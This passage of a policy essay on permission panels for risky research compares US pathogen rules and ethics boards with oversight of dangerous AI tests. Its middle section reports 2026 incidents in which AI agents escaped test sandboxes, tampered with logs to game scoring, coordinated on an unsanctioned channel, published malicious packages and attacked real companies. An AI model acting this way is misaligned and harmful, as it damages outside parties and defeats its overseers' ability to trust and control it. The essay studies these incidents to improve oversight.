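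This second condition largely determines which experiments are covered. The fifth outcome on the list, for example, is any change in host range, in either direction. Scientists often make such a change when they adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can study the disease in an animal. The list alone would cover a lot of ordinary laboratory work, so researchers have to rely on their estimate of the consequences, which is probably what experts disagree about most.

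Researchers also have to estimate how likely these outcomes are. The government bans research with a "substantial risk" of one of them but merely reviews research that "could potentially result in" one. Under its definitions, research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy attaches no numbers to these terms, so one virologist may regard a 2% chance as highly unlikely while another regards it as non-trivial.

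The lead researcher must state in a signed attestation whether a test needs permission, and the institution must attest that the answer is correct. Even scientists who think their work is harmless must sign, which is useful because nobody can later claim that the question never came up. The funding agency also reads the attestations on proposals it is considering, so it can spot a proposal that the researcher has put in the wrong category.

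### The dispute over the wording

Critics expect the definitions to be too loose in some cases and too strict in others. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, as saying that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries more weight than criticism from an opponent of regulation would, because he has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research. He had also raised doubts about the 2025 executive order behind the policy, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted at the time that several experts found the order's wording vague and overly broad.

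Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, raises a more basic objection in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. She says researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The rule requiring researchers to stop work that may have become prohibited only partly addresses her objection. It takes effect once a researcher has reason to think the agent may have become more dangerous, and by then the more dangerous agent may already exist.

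Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told *Science* that the instructions for weighing risks against benefits were too broad and could confuse researchers who want to comply. He also said the heavy reporting duties and penalties might drive scientists away from valuable work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he argues for spending on safer laboratories and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant interviewed in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), questioned whether the government needed a new review body, asking what gap it would fill and who would choose its members.

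There is already some evidence on these predictions, because NIH had spent the previous year applying the executive order's definition, which the 2026 policy largely repeats. By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged 172 more for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. NIH had put twelve of the tuberculosis awards in the category for making an agent resistant to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system.

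To prove that a gene causes resistance, a scientist may have to make a resistant bacterium, which is literally what the definition describes. The concern has some basis, since tuberculosis killed 1.3 million people in a year and a resistant strain is harder to treat. But antibiotics usually work against the disease and it spreads slowly, so scientists don't generally expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Suspending some antibody studies is harder to defend, because according to Huxiu those projects did not work directly with a pathogen.

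The most instructive part of the episode is a dispute within NIH over who should apply the definition. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed the ones they thought safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, made them submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, describes this as overruling the agency's experts on nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. NIH replied in a public post, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that its director's office had asked for projects that "could potentially" meet the definition and that the staff should not have shortened the list.

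Both sides have a point, because they were using different triggers. The long list was correct for projects that might qualify, and the short one for projects that were dangerous. NIH's defence would be stronger if the pause had been short and allowed exceptions. But NIH (2025) refused to consider requests for exceptions, and the projects were still on hold when the 2026 policy came out. The government set deadlines of late October for the new review body and mid-November for the guidance that would let the projects resume. By then some researchers had waited well over a year for anyone to look at their case.

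The government has replied to critics that lists were the wrong tool. HHS, the US health department, says the policy is based on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens" and preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), calls it a comprehensive framework based on risk. He has also argued that funding agencies will no longer review their own work. These are good arguments for covering more pathogens and for an outside reviewer, but they don't resolve the complaint that two honest researchers could read the definition and sign opposite attestations, which the government has left to the guidance.

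The policy excludes purely computational research, so its rules apply to a biological agent designed on a computer only once a proposal includes plans to create or modify it. For the excluded research, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are coming together. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration's AI plan had warned a year earlier that AI could create new ways to make harmful pathogens.

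The line makes sense for biologists, because a design on a computer can't infect a technician and much harmless biology is done on computers, but it is wrong for AI testing. An evaluator could ask a model without safeguards to design a more transmissible virus, get a working answer and store it on a badly protected server without needing approval. The policy counts information hazards among the possible harms of research, yet this hazard would arise before any laboratory work began.

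### Would the testers have applied?

In 2026 several AI tests harmed or threatened people outside the test. For each test, one can ask what the tester knew beforehand and whether it would have applied to a panel if one had existed.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick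 the scoring system, including by tampering with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI would have had no reason to apply under a rule for tests that can reach real systems, because it had put the agents in an environment built to stop that. Inspectors would probably have agreed that it didn't need to, since they couldn't have found a flaw that nobody knew existed. A rule for tests that tell capable models to break into computers would have covered the case, but a panel might well have approved the test because the environment was isolated.

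OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three incidents in July and another in August. All four happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built, in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and the internet was open.

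- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and kept going after it had recognised that the company was real.
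- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic would not have applied for permission to run these tests under a rule about access to real systems, because neither it nor its partner knew that the connection was open. Nor would it have applied under a rule that relied on its own judgment of the danger, because an exercise with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", as Anthropic put it afterwards. But Anthropic did know that it was running the models without their cybersecurity safeguards, which it describes as standard for such tests. A rule based on that would have required an application every time.

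An application might even have prevented the accidents, because an inspector could have found the fault. If applicants had been required to prove that the test machines could not reach the internet, somebody would have had to try the connection. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the British government. Between 25 and 28 July, its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that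 the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In this case the tester, AISI, knew the important facts, although it called the test "a routine cyber evaluation". AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off to see what an attacker could do with them. Any sensible trigger for requiring permission would have covered this test, if the rule also applied to government testers.

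The application would still have understated the danger. AISI had set the challenges up wrongly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not realised that models with safety training needed telling. A panel could have asked what the agents were forbidden to do, but a ban in the prompt may not have been enough. AISI confirmed in an October follow-up that Mythos 5 was behind the attempt on the open-source project. When Anthropic re-ran parts of its own Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

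### What a tester cannot declare

These cases support a serious argument against exemption panels. A panel learns only about the dangers that applicants recognise and declare, but the worst accidents tend to come from dangers they don't recognise. In five of the six incidents above, the tester thought it had sealed the test off from the outside world, so a panel that relied on testers to report dangerous tests would have received an application for only one of the six.

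The tally makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because laboratories that correctly identify a dangerous test and contain it properly don't appear in incident reports. So we can't use the figures to estimate what share of dangerous tests would go undeclared, but they show that careful organisations with strong reasons to avoid a scandal can be wrong about their own tests.

Companies can also be wrong about a test after it has happened. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the January incident. It found the incident only while collecting material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it also thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had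 been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. If a company needs six weeks and several research methods to understand a test that has already happened, a panel shouldn't put much trust in its forecast of the next one.

Still, the argument only works against triggers that depend on the tester's opinion. Whether a test could harm outsiders is a matter of opinion, and the testers here would mostly have said it couldn't. But testers know whether a test tells the model to break into a computer, and in all six incidents it did. Panel designers can choose questions that applicants are able to answer, even if applicants don't see every danger.

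An applicant could still answer falsely. The American pathogen policy deals with this through audits and penalties, which depend on someone being able to inspect the records. An AI company could hide a test more easily than a university could hide a virus laboratory, because the only trace of a test may be files on the company's own servers.

### Europe's research exemption

In the EU, it is unclear whether existing law covers these tests. Pannu and colleagues note that the AI Act does not apply to models used exclusively for scientific research. Article 2(8) contains a broader exclusion, which exempts research, testing and development until a developer puts the model on the market or into service. In *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exempts the hacking tests. The European Commission may disagree, since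 Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The plain wording supports the lawyers' reading. Anthropic, for example, says its four incidents happened in tests it regularly runs before release, the period the exclusion covers.

Two textual arguments support the other side. The stronger one relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A company could answer that the duty begins only once the model is on the market, but then "development" would cover little more than later changes to a model already on sale. The weaker argument is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and a test that breaks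 into a real company has reached the real world. But the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to collect data on whether it meets the Act's requirements, and an accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well.

The Article 55 reading seems somewhat stronger for a company that already sells powerful models in Europe and is testing its next one than for a developer that has never released anything. Which reading prevails will affect fines and incident reports, but it won't create a permission system. Even on the strict reading, the Act requires developers to manage a test's risks, not to get approval before starting it. A European panel for such tests would need either a new law or companies that agreed to submit to it.

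### Candidate triggers for AI tests

The table sets six possible triggers against the 2026 incidents. The judgements assume an honest tester.

| A test needs permission if... | 2026 incidents it would have caught | What it would miss | What it would catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model is on a published list | Those with released, named models | Internal and early versions; models newer than the list | Harmless tests of listed models |
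| the developer's previous model scored above a set level in hacking or biology | Probably most, depending on the level | Sudden jumps in ability | Harmless tests of capable models |
| the model's safeguards are off | Anthropic's four and AISI's | Tests in which a user gets round safeguards that are on | Measurements that involve no harmful task |
| the task is to attack a computer system or design something harmful | All six | Harm that nobody asked the model to do | Beginners' exercises with weak models |
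| the test can reach real systems or people | AISI's; perhaps Anthropic's four, if applicants had to prove isolation | Escapes through unknown flaws, as at OpenAI | Ordinary work with internet access |
| the tester thinks serious harm is possible | Perhaps none | Every danger the tester overlooks | Little, unless penalties make testers overcautious |

No single row is good enough. A reasonable starting point would combine the score with the task and require permission when a developer whose last model was already a capable hacker tells the next one to hack something, and similarly for biology. A student who sets a weak model a beginner's exercise would not need permission. This rule would probably have covered most of the six incidents, though it might have missed the January one if officials had based the threshold score on later models.

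The American attestation is worth copying for tests that fall outside this rule. A developer would sign a short statement that the rule does not cover a test and attach evidence for the facts it could easily get wrong, above all a record of a failed attempt to reach the internet from the test machine. This takes little effort and is aimed at the mistake behind four of the six incidents.

The combined rule would still miss a model that does serious damage during a test in which nobody asked for an attack, such as a long programming task. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. If that's right, the gap is tolerable for now. Closing it would mean requiring permission for nearly every test of a capable AI agent.

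## Choosing the members and the deciding authority

The people best able to judge applications for high-risk tests usually have some reason to want the tests to go ahead. They may belong to the applicant's profession, hope to work for the applicant, or need the applicant's goodwill to study the model.

A panel can be captured even when nobody is dishonest. Applicants care a great deal about each decision and return often with new applications. The people a bad decision would harm are scattered, mostly don't know that the panel is meeting, and have nobody there to argue for them. The panel also learns most of what it knows about a test from the applicant, so its members can gradually come to see risks the way applicants do. Politicians can also influence the panel through appointments, which they often control.

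### Experts, lay members and officials

Experts can catch a technical mistake, such as a test network that still has a route to the internet. But engineers and microbiologists have no special authority on whether a test is worth its risk to outsiders. Panels include lay members partly to raise that question on their behalf.

The evidence on whether lay members contribute effectively is mixed. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the 28 non-scientists on NIH's 14 ethics boards said they contributed to decisions and that other members listened to them. At university medical centres, by contrast, outside and non-scientist members said they felt badly prepared and not respected. These are members' own accounts, so they don't show whether lay members changed any decisions. Still, a lay member who feels unprepared is unlikely to challenge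 a room of specialists, so a panel that wants lay members to influence decisions should brief them before meetings and appoint more than one.

American rules also make it easy to leave outsiders out of decisions. Every ethics board must have a member with no tie to its institution, but the board can vote when that member is away, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

Officials know the law, can get security clearance more easily and are available during the working week. The members of university and hospital boards are mostly unpaid volunteers with other jobs, which is one reason those boards meet less often than commercial ones. But the government may have a stake in the decision, and a panel of civil servants would sometimes be judging an application from colleagues. Britain's AISI ran one of the tests that went wrong in July 2026, and American intelligence staff were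 using Mythos for their own work.

### Who has the last word

A minister or agency head who makes the final decision can answer for it in parliament or in court, and may know things that a panel can't, such as secret intelligence about what an enemy can already do. But the authority can ignore a purely advisory panel or take away its role, as the US government did with its biosecurity board after the bird flu dispute.

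A panel whose decisions are binding is harder to ignore than an advisory one, but its members don't answer to voters. Politicians also have more reason to fill a panel with allies if it has the final say.

Two of the panels already described offer useful compromises. In the English patient-records system, the authority can overrule its advisers but must do so openly. In the American system, an ethics board's refusal is final, but its approval can be overruled.

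The American rule seems the better starting point for dangerous AI tests, because wrongly approving a test can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, while wrongly refusing one usually just delays the work. The main objection is that delay can also be dangerous, since defenders need to measure a model's abilities quickly if attackers already have them. A government could keep an emergency power to overrule refusals, but it would need to publish each use afterwards to avoid treating every urgent case as an emergency.

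### Boards that applicants pay

In the United States, a company that wants to run a drug trial can pay a private ethics board, independent of any hospital or university, to review it. GAO found that these boards' share of research on investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, though the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by slowing the university boards. Two companies with private equity backing, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021.

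Speed explains much of this growth. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two in-house boards said about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to represent the industry, but interviews reported in *Members of the Same Club* also suggest that speed matters. Someone at one board said that with drug companies "faster turn-around pays off", since they send more business to a board with a good record. The article also describes applicants who shop around for a board.

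GAO had tested what such shopping could achieve, and Kutz (2009) described the test to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. GAO's investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several products that the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, lists as examples of significant risk, and the investigators kept parts of the study plan vague. They searched online for independent boards and sent the plan to three that asked for less initial paperwork than others.

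One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits and described the plan in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device. Nobody there checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of it. The other two boards rejected the plan. One asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, and an employee there later called the plan "junk". A member of the other board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

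GAO also set up a fake ethics board, which had a mailbox instead of an office and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company asked the board to approve a new clinic for trials involving invasive surgery. Because the trials were privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates, the board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency. It did register with the health department, which then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company.

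Coast IRB, the board that had approved the device, complained to Congress that the sting operation was illegal and that no real client had ever defrauded it, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009). The FDA sent Coast a warning letter. Within weeks, Coast announced that it would close and move its trials, reportedly about 300, to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

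Coast was partly right, because ethics review does assume that applicants are who they say they are. But a search of a public database would have exposed the lie about the FDA.

The test is much stronger evidence against letting applicants choose their reviewer than against payment. GAO picked boards with light paperwork, as an impatient company might, and needed only one of the three to approve the plan. The evidence against payment is weaker because all three boards were commercial and two of them rejected the plan. GAO also didn't send it to any university boards, which might have missed the same things.

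### Are commercial boards worse?

*Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot, 2006) presents both sides of the question in its title. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, thought the complaint about profit was mostly ideological. He wrote that university boards judge their members' colleagues, that universities want the money and prestige that trials bring, and that many charge drug companies fees similar to those of for-profit boards. He pointed out that the well-known suspensions of research, including those at Johns Hopkins and Duke, were all at academic institutions, and that four of the first eight organisations to win full accreditation were for-profit boards.

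Some of Emanuel's other evidence was wrong. He had written that federal regulators brought in WIRB, the largest commercial board, to re-review research at universities they had suspended. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, asked the head of the federal office concerned, who said the office had never done so. They also objected to Emanuel's claim that the office had never suspended a for-profit board, because the office regulates institutions, not boards.

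Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott agreed that university boards have conflicts of interest, but thought this was no reason to build another conflict into the system. A company that finds one board too strict can go to the next. They also cited a report in *Bloomberg Markets* that WIRB had once reversed a decision under pressure from a trial's sponsor, using a panel made up mostly of substitute members.

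Both sides accepted that nobody had good data comparing the two kinds of board, and nobody seems to have produced any since. According to an HHS summary, researchers don't yet know how to compare commercial boards with those at academic medical centres. The closest evidence is GAO's count of FDA inspections from 2010 to 2021. Inspectors found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of inspections of independent boards, against 4% overall. But only 31 organisations ran independent boards in 2021, so a few bad inspections could account for the gap. The FDA's letters to boards also mostly concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures, which reveal little about whether a board approves dangerous studies. So nobody has shown either that commercial boards are worse or that they are as good.

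The think tank IFP would go further and let every academic researcher with federal funding choose an outside board. It argues that a board with thousands of cases a year becomes more consistent, and that a board outside the university is free of pressure from powerful professors. IFP says the risk of going out of business after a failed audit would discourage boards from competing by lowering their standards. GAO's figures cast doubt on this. The health department's research protection office inspects less than 1% of the boards it oversees each year. It finished its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022, and that board had broken the rules. IFP also asks for more spot checks and compulsory accreditation, and its proposal depends heavily on them.

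I think applicants to an AI panel should be allowed to pay for the review but not to choose who conducts it. After a scandal over drug trials on asylum seekers, Basel, in Switzerland, gave each ethics board exclusive jurisdiction so that applicants couldn't shop around, and the Swiss Supreme Court upheld the rules. AI developers could pay a yearly levy into a common fund, so that the panel's income wouldn't depend on how many tests it approves. Penn Medicine describes a related proposal by Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld for non-profit ethics boards that are separate from research institutions but have the efficiency of commercial boards.

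### Colleagues judging colleagues

A university board usually doesn't depend on fees, but its members may know the researchers whose work they review. In a 2015 survey of academic board members cited by GAO, 25% of those who reported a conflict of interest had voted on a study in which they had one, and 32% hadn't always left the room for the discussion. The share who hadn't always disclosed their conflicts had fallen to 20%, from 45% in a 2005 study. Federal rules barred members with a conflict from taking part in these reviews throughout this period, so a ban alone evidently isn't enough.

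The best-known American case of conflicts of interest in medical research is that of Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. According to IFP, the lead researcher had a large financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the university depended on the same company for research funding and had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy. The bodies overseeing the trial consisted largely of university staff.

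Dual-use research in the United States had a similar weakness for years, because the researcher's own institution and the agency funding the work reviewed it, and both could gain from approving it. It is much harder to tell whether this distorted decisions. The national biosecurity board, which included many scientists, first asked for cuts to the bird flu papers, which a captured board would have been unlikely to do, and then backed publication of revised versions. That change could mean that the members were protecting their profession, or that new information had changed their minds. The cases that never left a local committee are more worrying, because outsiders had little chance to debate them.

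The single review body in the 2026 policy deals with both problems, because it is independent of the applicant's institution and the applicant can't choose another reviewer. But anyone who wants to influence the reviews has only one body to target.

### Politicians and the power to appoint

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and named replacements within days. In 2026 he changed the Preventive Services Task Force without dismissing anyone. The task force assesses services such as cancer screening, and its findings determine what health insurers have to cover. According to CIDRAP's *Kennedy names 8 new members to preventive services task force*, Kennedy had cancelled several of its meetings, and it hadn't met for more than a year when he added eight members to the eight still serving,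 which made his appointees half the panel.

The American Medical Association objected that many of the new members were specialists, while the task force had traditionally relied on primary care doctors. That doesn't prove capture, since the new members are mostly practising doctors and the association is itself a professional body with views on who should sit on such panels. Kennedy argued that Americans deserved recommendations based on objective science. But whatever his reasons, one official was able to stop a panel from working and then reshape it.

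A rule against dismissing members would not have prevented this. Members would also need fixed terms that end in different years, a minimum number of meetings that the government can't cancel, and more than one appointing body. An AI panel would need the same protections. If one department could appoint the whole panel, it could use the panel to punish a company it was in a dispute with, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in 2026.

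Capture by a profession and capture by politicians can be hard to tell apart. In the NIH dispute over tuberculosis projects, one side saw politicians overriding experts, and the other could say that scientists had been quietly exempting their own field. Guarding against one kind of capture also makes it harder to guard against the other, because making a panel independent of ministers usually gives the profession more control over who joins it.

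### An independent majority in practice

The Advisory Group for Data advises NHS England, which runs the health service in England, on who may use its national data collections. The group includes NHS England's own staff, whose knowledge of the data is useful, alongside independent specialists and lay people. If members vote, the independent ones must be in the majority.

NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 7 August 2025, records what happened when too few independent members were available. The count was three independent members and three from NHS England. The group agreed that if it came to a vote, one of the NHS England members would stand aside, which would leave the outsiders with a majority of three to two. With that arrangement the meeting still had a quorum under the group's terms of reference. (The attendance list also names a fourth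 independent member, marked as an observer for part of the agenda, so the shortage may not have affected every item.)

The fix was free and quick, and the public can read about it. The group also showed some independence that day. It supported three applications and declined to support a fourth, a study of children's cancer treatment, because it couldn't see a legal basis for linking patient records with genetic data as the applicants wanted. The chair had declared a professional connection to that application through her work at Genomics England, a company that holds genetic data. The group had decided that this was not a conflict, and it decided the same about the other two links declared at the meeting. The chair's connection evidently didn't help the applicants, but a panel whose members rule on one another's conflicts will tend to be lenient, and an outside official could make those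 rulings better.

Another weakness in the attendance was that both lay members were absent. Two of the three NHS England members were deputies for colleagues who couldn't come, but nobody stood in for the lay members, although three independent advisers attended as observers. The rule protected the balance between staff and outsiders but not the balance between specialists and the public. An AI panel could avoid this by naming deputies for every kind of member and requiring a lay member to be present for every decision.

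### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate is weak evidence that a panel has been captured, though people who suspect capture often cite it. If four of 100 applications deserve refusal, a careful panel approves 96 and one that never refuses approves all 100. Over a year, chance variation in the quality of applications could easily hide a difference that small.

Applications are also improved or dropped before anyone votes on them. Two of the studies that the Advisory Group for Data supported in August 2025 came from the same firm, working for the drug company Takeda. The group had given early advice on both, and in its minutes it praised the work NHS England's staff had done on them since. By then the group was likely to support them, and the main scrutiny had come earlier.

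The number of changes a panel demands isn't enough to judge the quality of its decisions either. In an early study of American ethics boards by Gray and colleagues, which the National Academies summarise, 14% of boards modified every study they saw. Boards most often changed the consent forms, but the modified forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. Rosenfeld (2020) argues in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that figures such as the median waiting time describe a board's administration fairly well, but that assessing its decisions requires a judgement about what a good decision is.

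A low approval rate can also be a sign of capture. If the largest AI developers had seats on a panel, they might be happy for it to refuse small competitors. GAO's method is more informative than any approval rate because it used an application that every board should have refused. With one fake device, GAO found a clear difference between three boards that their overall approval rates might not have revealed.

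### Who could sit on an AI panel

Independent experts are probably harder to find for frontier AI than for medical research, because a handful of companies own the most capable models. The 2026 accidents give a rough idea of who has experience of dangerous tests. OpenAI and Anthropic ran five of the six tests, and an outside partner built the exercises for Anthropic's four. AISI, which ran the other, needs companies to supply the models it tests and has hired some of its senior researchers from them. METR, which studied OpenAI's incident, also relies on access that companies grant. An evaluator in that position can feel some pressure even if it isn't paid, since it might lose access to a developer's next model if it votes against that developer.

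Nobody keeps a public register of these ties in AI. In American medicine, Open Payments lists what drug and device companies pay doctors, and one of the boards that GAO interviewed uses it to check for conflicts that members haven't declared. An AI version would be cheap, and would have to cover shares, free computing and access to models as well as fees.

The EU relaxed its conflict-of-interest rules for the scientific panel that advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI models. The draft rules of October 2024 required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version only requires independence from the companies that provide these models, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). During the term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor party to a contractual arrangement" with such a provider. On its own, that condition doesn't exclude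 somebody who left a developer the month before, or who still holds its shares, which could be worth far more than a consulting fee.

There is a decent argument for the looser rule, because a ban on every tie might leave a panel that can't understand the applications. Medical boards sometimes lack expertise even without strict rules. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* reports a survey in which 27 of the 130 American boards that review neurological trials had no member with expertise in neurological diseases. In the same survey, 41% of board chairs had been investigators on an early-phase trial, which is a tie to the profession and also a good reason to trust them to read a trial plan. AI knowledge goes out of date faster than most medical knowledge, so banning former employees for several years would exclude many of the people who understand current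 models.

American ethics rules get round this by letting a member with a conflict answer the board's questions but not take part in the review. An AI panel could do the same with developers' current employees and with evaluators who depend on developers. They would explain how a test works and where it could go wrong, preferably in writing so that the panel can check their claims later, and leave before the discussion. People who recently left a developer could vote if they had sold their shares and the application did not come from their former employer. Experts from rival companies would be the best at finding flaws in a test plan, but they might exaggerate them, so the panel should also hear from the applicant.

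A panel of outsiders that relies on expert witnesses has less expertise among its members, and a witness can still mislead it. The panel could reduce its dependence on witnesses by employing a few technical staff, paid from the levy at close to industry rates. It would also need a legal right to examine the model, so that its members never have to ask a developer for access.

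## Sorting applications and keeping pace with demand

Few independent people can understand an application, so a panel has to choose which cases get their full attention. Panels usually give new or sensitive cases to the whole committee and send cases similar to ones already decided to a few members for faster review. They also tell people which activities don't need an application.

### The precedent route for patient records

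The Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on the use of English and Welsh patient records without consent. The Health Research Authority's *Precedent set criteria* lists 11 situations eligible for the group's fast route, all of which full meetings have discussed often enough to reach a standing view. In one, a researcher needs to search records to find patients to invite into a study. In another, an observer sits in while doctors discuss their patients.

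The group expects applications in each category to meet certain conditions. A researcher inviting patients may send only one reminder letter, for example, and someone copying out anonymous data at a hospital should normally finish in about six months.

Some categories cover a method instead of a purpose. For example, specialists report cases of rare childhood diseases and rare eye conditions through a standard secure system developed with the group, so a new study using it raises few new questions, mainly about which data it collects.

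An application with any of seven features goes to a full meeting even if it fits a category. The features include genetic data, information about abuse or prisoners, a new national database, commercial use, and a request with no end date. An applicant can check for nearly all of them without judging how risky the project is.

Applicants choose the route and name the category themselves, according to *Preparing & submitting applications*, the help pages of IRAS, the UK's online system for research approvals. If members on the fast route find an excluded feature or an unexpected complication, they pass the case to the next full meeting and tell the applicant why, according to the Health Research Authority's *CAG precedent set review pathway*. An applicant who wrongly chooses the fast route therefore loses time, but the case still gets a full review.

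The fast route uses fewer people. The Health Research Authority's *Precedent Set Minutes 09 June 2023* (2023) lists four cases, each handled by three members working by correspondence. A full meeting of the Confidentiality Advisory Group in September 2022 had nine members.

The criteria also give examples of activities that need no application, such as watching a public waiting area or sitting in on a reception staff meeting. These examples spare researchers from applying just to be safe, and a list of harmless AI tests could do the same.

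### A week faster, with a third of the people

The group settled 130 applications in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Number of applications receiving a final outcome from Confidentiality Advisory Group* (2026). For research, there were 51 full and 51 precedent applications, and for other purposes there were 23 full and 5 precedent applications. The Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group meetings and minutes* (2025) lists 18 full meetings that year, so the group settled about four of the 74 full applications per meeting.

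The median full review for research took 31 days and the median precedent review took 23, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). For other purposes the medians were 25 and 15 days. All four were well within the group's targets of 60 days for full review and 30 for precedent review. But precedent review saved researchers only about a week, and only three days in the last quarter of 2025. Its main benefit is freeing members' time.

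Much of the wait for a full review probably comes from the meeting schedule. The 18 meetings were about 19 days apart on average, with a five-week gap in the summer. Weekly meetings could shorten the wait even if members read applications no faster.

Emergency meetings show how much of the delay this would remove. The Health Research Authority (2026) reports that an ethics committee reviewed an Ebola vaccine trial five days after Oxford researchers applied on 24 June. The final opinion came on 13 July, 19 days after the application, compared with the usual 29 days for drug trials.

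Full research reviews have become faster since 2019 and 2020, when the median was 45 days, but it is less clear by how much. The Health Research Authority's *Median number of days taken to receive a final outcome* (2025) gave 24 days for 2024, while the 2026 release gives 30 for the same year without explaining the change. The group has held steady since 2024 if the later figure is right, but slowed noticeably in 2025 if the earlier one is.

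Lower demand may explain some of the improvement. The group settled 78 full research applications in 2020, the most in any year since 2018, and the fewest in 2025. In 2023 the pressure came from NHS England passing a national application to local health boards, which turned one application into 26, according to the Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group* (2026). The median time for full research reviews rose from 32 days to 38 that year. Those 26 applications were not for research, but the same members had to read both kinds.

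### Panels with thousands of cases

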